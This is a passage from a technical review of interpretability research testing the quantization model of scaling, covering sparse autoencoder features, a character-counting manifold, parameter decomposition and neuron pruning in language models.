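The transfer tests on GPT-2 complicate this result, because one set of edges was enough whether the prompt mentioned the recipient first or second. With direct ablation, the recipient-second circuit scored 0.94 on its own prompts and 0.93 on recipient-first prompts. The recipient-first circuit scored 0.87 on its own prompts but only 0.54 on recipient-second prompts. This does not contradict Franco and colleagues' finding, because an edge that remains in a circuit can carry information along any direction, and the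 two kinds of prompt may produce different signals on the same edges. Testing this would require ablating single directions and leaving the rest of each edge intact.

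## Do the groups and features found correspond to the theory's units?

Examples can share a circuit or a gradient direction without sharing a quantum. In the quantization model, a quantum is a part of the network, and a match would have to meet four conditions:

- The unit is separable. Removing it damages the predictions that rely on it and leaves others intact.
- Its uses are countable. Researchers can tell for any example whether the unit helps, and so measure its use frequency p_k.
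- It recurs across model sizes. A larger network has the units of a smaller one.
- Units arrive in order of frequency. Those found only in the larger network have lower use frequencies than the shared ones.

The examples in each QDG cluster can be counted, but the clusters do not identify a part of the model that can be removed. The circuits from DCD-Cluster were tested by ablation, but researchers wrote the prompts used to find them, so nobody knows how often predicting natural text requires these circuits.

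### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of parts. For an activation vector x, it computes a strength f_i for each feature on a long list and rebuilds x as

x̂ = Σ f_i · d_i

where d_i is the direction of feature i. Training reduces the distance between x and x̂ while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. The researcher chooses the length of the list, known as the dictionary size.

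Features have two advantages over clusters as candidates for quanta. Several features can be active on one token, which suits polygenic examples, and it is easy to count the tokens on which each feature is active.

The best evidence for a match comes from Templeton and co-authors, who found in 2024 that larger autoencoders have features for rarer chemical elements. This resembles the quanta sequence, in which growth adds rarer items. But only the autoencoder grew, not the language model. A small autoencoder lowers its error most by representing common things, so larger autoencoders would add elements in order of frequency even if the language model had learned them all gradually and in parallel. A test of the theory would have to compare language models of different sizes, using autoencoders large enough that their capacity didn't limit which features they found.

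Feature splitting makes the comparison harder. When the dictionary grows, one broad feature often splits into several narrower ones. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* using transcoders, which are similar to autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. The number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary, from about 4,000 to about 32,000, and a geometric check indicated that many of the added features were splits of existing ones. In the extreme, a dictionary could have one feature for every training example. The chemical elements could also be an example of splitting, if a small autoencoder has one feature for uncommon metals and a larger one has a feature for each metal.

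Splitting also affects how often features are used. If every feature split into the same number of equally common parts, the frequencies would still follow a power law with the same exponent. If common features split into more parts than rare ones, the frequencies would fall more slowly with rank. If the number of parts were proportional to a feature's frequency, all the parts would be equally common and the power law would disappear. The exponent measured from a list of features therefore depends partly on how the dictionary splits them.

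### Counting the characters in a line

Some features are samples from a continuous quantity rather than separate items. The clearest case is predicting line breaks in text with a fixed line width, a skill that QDG had picked out as a cluster in the smallest Pythia model. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced the same skill in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a large commercial model.

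To predict a line break, the model has to count the characters since the last one, infer the line width from earlier lines, work out how many characters remain, and compare that number with the length of the next word. It receives only a list of token numbers, so it has to learn how long each token is. The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put in new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks well at every width.

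For each count from 1 to 150, the researchers averaged the model's activations over many tokens. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variance. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, on which neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart unless the activations became very large, and 150 perpendicular directions, which would take up too much of the model's width.

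A dictionary of 10 million features contained ten for this character count. One feature was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so both were active at 50. The ranges were wider at higher counts. The two or three features active at a time were enough to rebuild the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature.

Many attention heads build the curve. Five heads in the first layer account for 93 per cent of the variation in the count, and 11 heads in the first two layers account for 97 per cent. Other heads rotate this curve to align it with a similar curve for line width, so they respond strongly when a certain number of characters remain. One of these heads responds about equally to 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model needs several heads with different offsets.

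The model uses the curve. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the curve's main dimensions from the activations, the loss rose sharply only where the next token was a line break. Swapping in the average activation for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

How many units this skill contains depends on what one counts:

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| QDG clusters for line breaks, in a small Pythia model | 1 |
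| Curves for the character count, in Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1 |
| Dimensions that contain most of the curve | 6 |
| Features for the character count | 10 |
| Attention heads in the first two layers used to estimate it | 11 |

Gurnee and colleagues treat the curve and the ten features as two descriptions of the same object. They call the added complexity of describing it in many small pieces a "complexity tax". On this view, treating each of the ten features as a unit gives too many units for one count.

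The whole skill may not be one quantum, even though the count, the line width and the comparison all serve the same predictions. A quantum is supposed to be indivisible, and this skill could exist in part. A count accurate to within 20 characters already helps to predict line breaks, and a more accurate one helps more. The heads in the second layer seem to sharpen an estimate from the first. A network could therefore acquire the skill gradually, although studying a finished model cannot show whether it did.

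The use frequency is also ambiguous. The model tracks the character count throughout a line, but removing the count matters mainly before line breaks, which is one token in 20 if a line has 80 characters and a token has four. The theory requires the fraction of tokens on which the features lower the loss. Feature dictionaries instead give the fraction on which the features are active, which would be about 20 times as high.

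The evidence only partly establishes that the same units recur in models of different sizes. Both the small Pythia model and Claude 3.5 Haiku can predict line breaks, but they may use different mechanisms. Testing this would require looking in the Pythia model for the curve and rotating heads found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Dividing the parameters instead

Parameter decomposition looks for units in a network's weights rather than in its activations. It splits the network's parameters into parts that add up to the original and finds which parts each example needs. An example can need several parts, so it doesn't have to belong to a single group.

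Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set out three aims: the parts should add up to the network's parameters, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each should be as simple as possible. Their method worked only on toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a cheaper and more robust version, which they demonstrated on slightly larger ones. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents:

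W = Σ u_c · v_cᵀ

Subcomponent c takes the part of the input that lies along v_c and outputs the result along u_c. A second network estimates the causal importance g_c of each subcomponent on each example, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (needed). During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g_c and 1 and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. It also pushes the importances towards zero, so that each example needs few subcomponents.

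The random numbers make this a strict test, because unneeded subcomponents must be removable in any combination. If two subcomponents cancel each other out, removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing only one changes it, so the method has to mark both as needed.

The same rule discourages splitting a subcomponent into several. If a decomposition replaced one subcomponent with ten near-copies and marked only one as needed on each example, the other nine would still be switched on at about half strength, making the output about 5.5 times its correct size. In Bushnaq and colleagues' tests, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available increased eightfold.

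#### From toy models to language models

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied the stochastic method to a two-layer transformer trained only to do induction and recovered the expected two-step circuit. Five of its six matrices needed one subcomponent each, but the sixth needed 11 because it has to carry the identity of any of 128 tokens. The method therefore split a circuit that researchers usually regard as one mechanism into 16 subcomponents.

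They also decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. Suppressing one subcomponent, active on "Woods", made "golf" much less likely and had little effect on the other sentence. For "basketball", the largest effect required suppressing two subcomponents, one for each part of the player's name. This single fact, a candidate quantum in the theory, was therefore spread over two subcomponents. However, a decomposition trained on only two sentences can put new computations into parts of the network that neither sentence uses. Christensen and Smith changed the training to discourage this and found similar effects on 100 synthetic facts.

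By 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed all of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model except the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. Their version of the method searches for the combinations of removals that do the most damage, instead of relying on random ones. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, by a looser count than in the splitting test, and processing a token required 205 of them on average. Many were active on a recognisable kind of text, such as coordinating conjunctions or words for times and places.

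The theory can be roughly checked against these numbers. The use frequencies of all the subcomponents must add up to 205, the average number needed per token. If frequencies followed k^(−1.083), the law implied by the fitted Pythia exponent, and the most common unit were needed on every token, they would add up to only about 13, even over an infinite list. With α = 0.5, the sum would be 2.6. Single subcomponents therefore cannot be quanta that follow this law from the first rank. Either a quantum would have to contain at least 16 subcomponents on average, or the law would have to apply only to the rarer subcomponents. The true mismatch may be smaller, because the figure of 205 includes subcomponents with very small importances. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for grouping subcomponents into larger components, but they seldom used it because most subcomponents were interpretable on their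 own.

The decomposition is also incomplete. Keeping only the subcomponents marked as needed raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training compute. If a network learns rare quanta last, the decomposition could miss them, and they are the ones that matter most to the theory. The subcomponents are also only partly separable. The removals found in a 20-step search for harmful ones changed the output distribution by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.83, but those found in 160 steps changed it by 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such a search would not be desirable, but they do not claim to know how much robustness is enough.

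Researchers have so far only partly decomposed larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters. A matrix can be split into a sum of pieces in many ways. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix is the sum of one piece that passes on the first coordinate and one that passes on the second, but it is also the sum of pieces along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Cao et al. choose among the possible splits by tying each piece to one feature of the activations.

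They then asked a language model to pick the odd one out of five examples, four of which activated the same piece. On the Gemma-2-2B matrix, it chose correctly 62 per cent of the time with their pieces. With pieces from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, it did so 20 per cent of the time, the rate expected from guessing. That method had done much better on a similar test with the four-layer model it was designed for, so it may have failed here because it was applied deep inside a larger model. Linking the pieces to features also has a drawback, because the researcher fixes the number of features in advance, and a dictionary that splits features will probably split the weights in the same way.

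### Skills spread across neurons

If each skill had its own neurons, removing the neurons that a skill does not need would leave a small network with only that skill. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud and colleagues tried this on networks that had learned two unrelated families of subtasks in the compositional version of multitask sparse parity. They removed the neurons that mattered least for a composite subtask in one family, then trained the network on that subtask for another 1,000 steps to repair the damage.

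Even when they removed as many neurons as the repair would allow, they could often still recover some performance on the other family. The amount of overlap varied greatly with the random seed, and in some networks pruning for one family did erase the other. A skill's location therefore seems to depend partly on chance in training.

A penalty on the weights could separate the skills afterwards. When the researchers trained a network further on one composite subtask and penalised each neuron's weights as a group, they could prune more neurons without losing that subtask, and they could no longer recover the other. But this training changes the network, so the result doesn't show that the two skills were separate to begin with.

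The result for language was starker. The researchers removed components from Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, choosing either those with the lowest attribution scores on Python code or components at random. After a moderate amount of further training on Python, the two versions performed equally well. The model apparently had no set of Python neurons to preserve, or at least none that could be found using attribution scores.

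This is weaker evidence against quanta than it first appears. Predicting Python takes very many skills, including many needed for English, so it is far from a single quantum. The scores agreed only moderately with the true effect of removing a component, and the further training may have rebuilt what the random removal destroyed. A skill can also be spread over many neurons and still be separable as a direction in parameter space. In Bushnaq and colleagues' model, one pair of subcomponents directs attention to recent tokens across several heads, and ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced that attention.

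The findings rule out the simple view that a quantum is a block of neurons or a single attention head. Michaud and colleagues also raise the more radical possibility that a model's general ability comes from one unified algorithm instead of a large collection of task-specific circuits. In that case, it might be impossible to extract a narrow model as strong as the general one.

### What a larger model might add

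In his 2026 essay, Michaud considers three accounts of what scaling adds. Each has different consequences for interpretability, the attempt to understand how models work internally.

Larger models may add rarer mechanisms to those in smaller models, which is an assumption of the quantization model. If so, knowledge about small models would carry over to large ones, and researchers could extend it one mechanism at a time. The main difficulty would be the number of mechanisms and the amount of text needed to observe the rarer ones. A mechanism used on one token in 10 million would appear only about 100 times in a billion tokens.

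Scaling may instead add mechanisms that are useful on a large share of text but harder to learn. Researchers could observe these mechanisms in a small sample of text, but a small model would not have them. The mechanisms might also be more complicated, and methods that look for simple, rarely active parts could split or miss them.

Large models might even solve the same problems by entirely different means than small ones. A mechanism found in a small model would then be a poor guide to a larger one, and researchers would have to start again at each size.

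The average loss cannot distinguish between adding a rarely used mechanism and adding a widely used one. A mechanism that lowers the loss by 10 nats on one token in 100,000 reduces the average by 0.0001 nats, and so does one that lowers it by 0.001 nats on one token in ten. Per-token losses are more informative, but most tokens in the Pythia models have gradual loss curves, which could result from either widely useful mechanisms or many rare quanta per token.

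Matching the parts of a small model with those of a larger one would be more direct. If scaling adds rarer mechanisms, most of the small model's parts should have counterparts in the larger model, and the larger model's unmatched parts should be active less often. If scaling adds harder mechanisms, many of the unmatched parts should be active often. If it changes the mechanisms wholesale, few parts should match. The matching method would have to be reliable, because failing to recognise the same mechanism in both models would look like a wholesale change.

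### The missing definition

Michaud concedes that no clean experiment can yet falsify the quanta hypothesis, because a quantum has no formal definition. The phrase "indivisible computational module" leaves unclear whether the ten character-count features are ten modules or one, and how much a module may improve after the network first learns it.

Without a definition of quanta, a defender of the hypothesis can explain away almost any negative result. If the frequencies of subcomponents do not follow a power law, quanta may be groups of subcomponents. If the groups do not recur in a larger model, the grouping method may have failed. If loss curves are gradual, the tokens may be polygenic. Each reply is reasonable, but together they leave almost no observation that would count against the hypothesis.

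A precise rule, even a somewhat arbitrary one, would remove much of this freedom. Researchers could, for example, define a quantum as a set of subcomponents that are needed on the same tokens at least 95 per cent of the time, and measure the frequency of each set in a small model. Before decomposing a larger model, they could then predict which of these sets it will share and how common its additional sets will be. A failed prediction would refute the hypothesis under that definition, though its defenders could still propose another definition.
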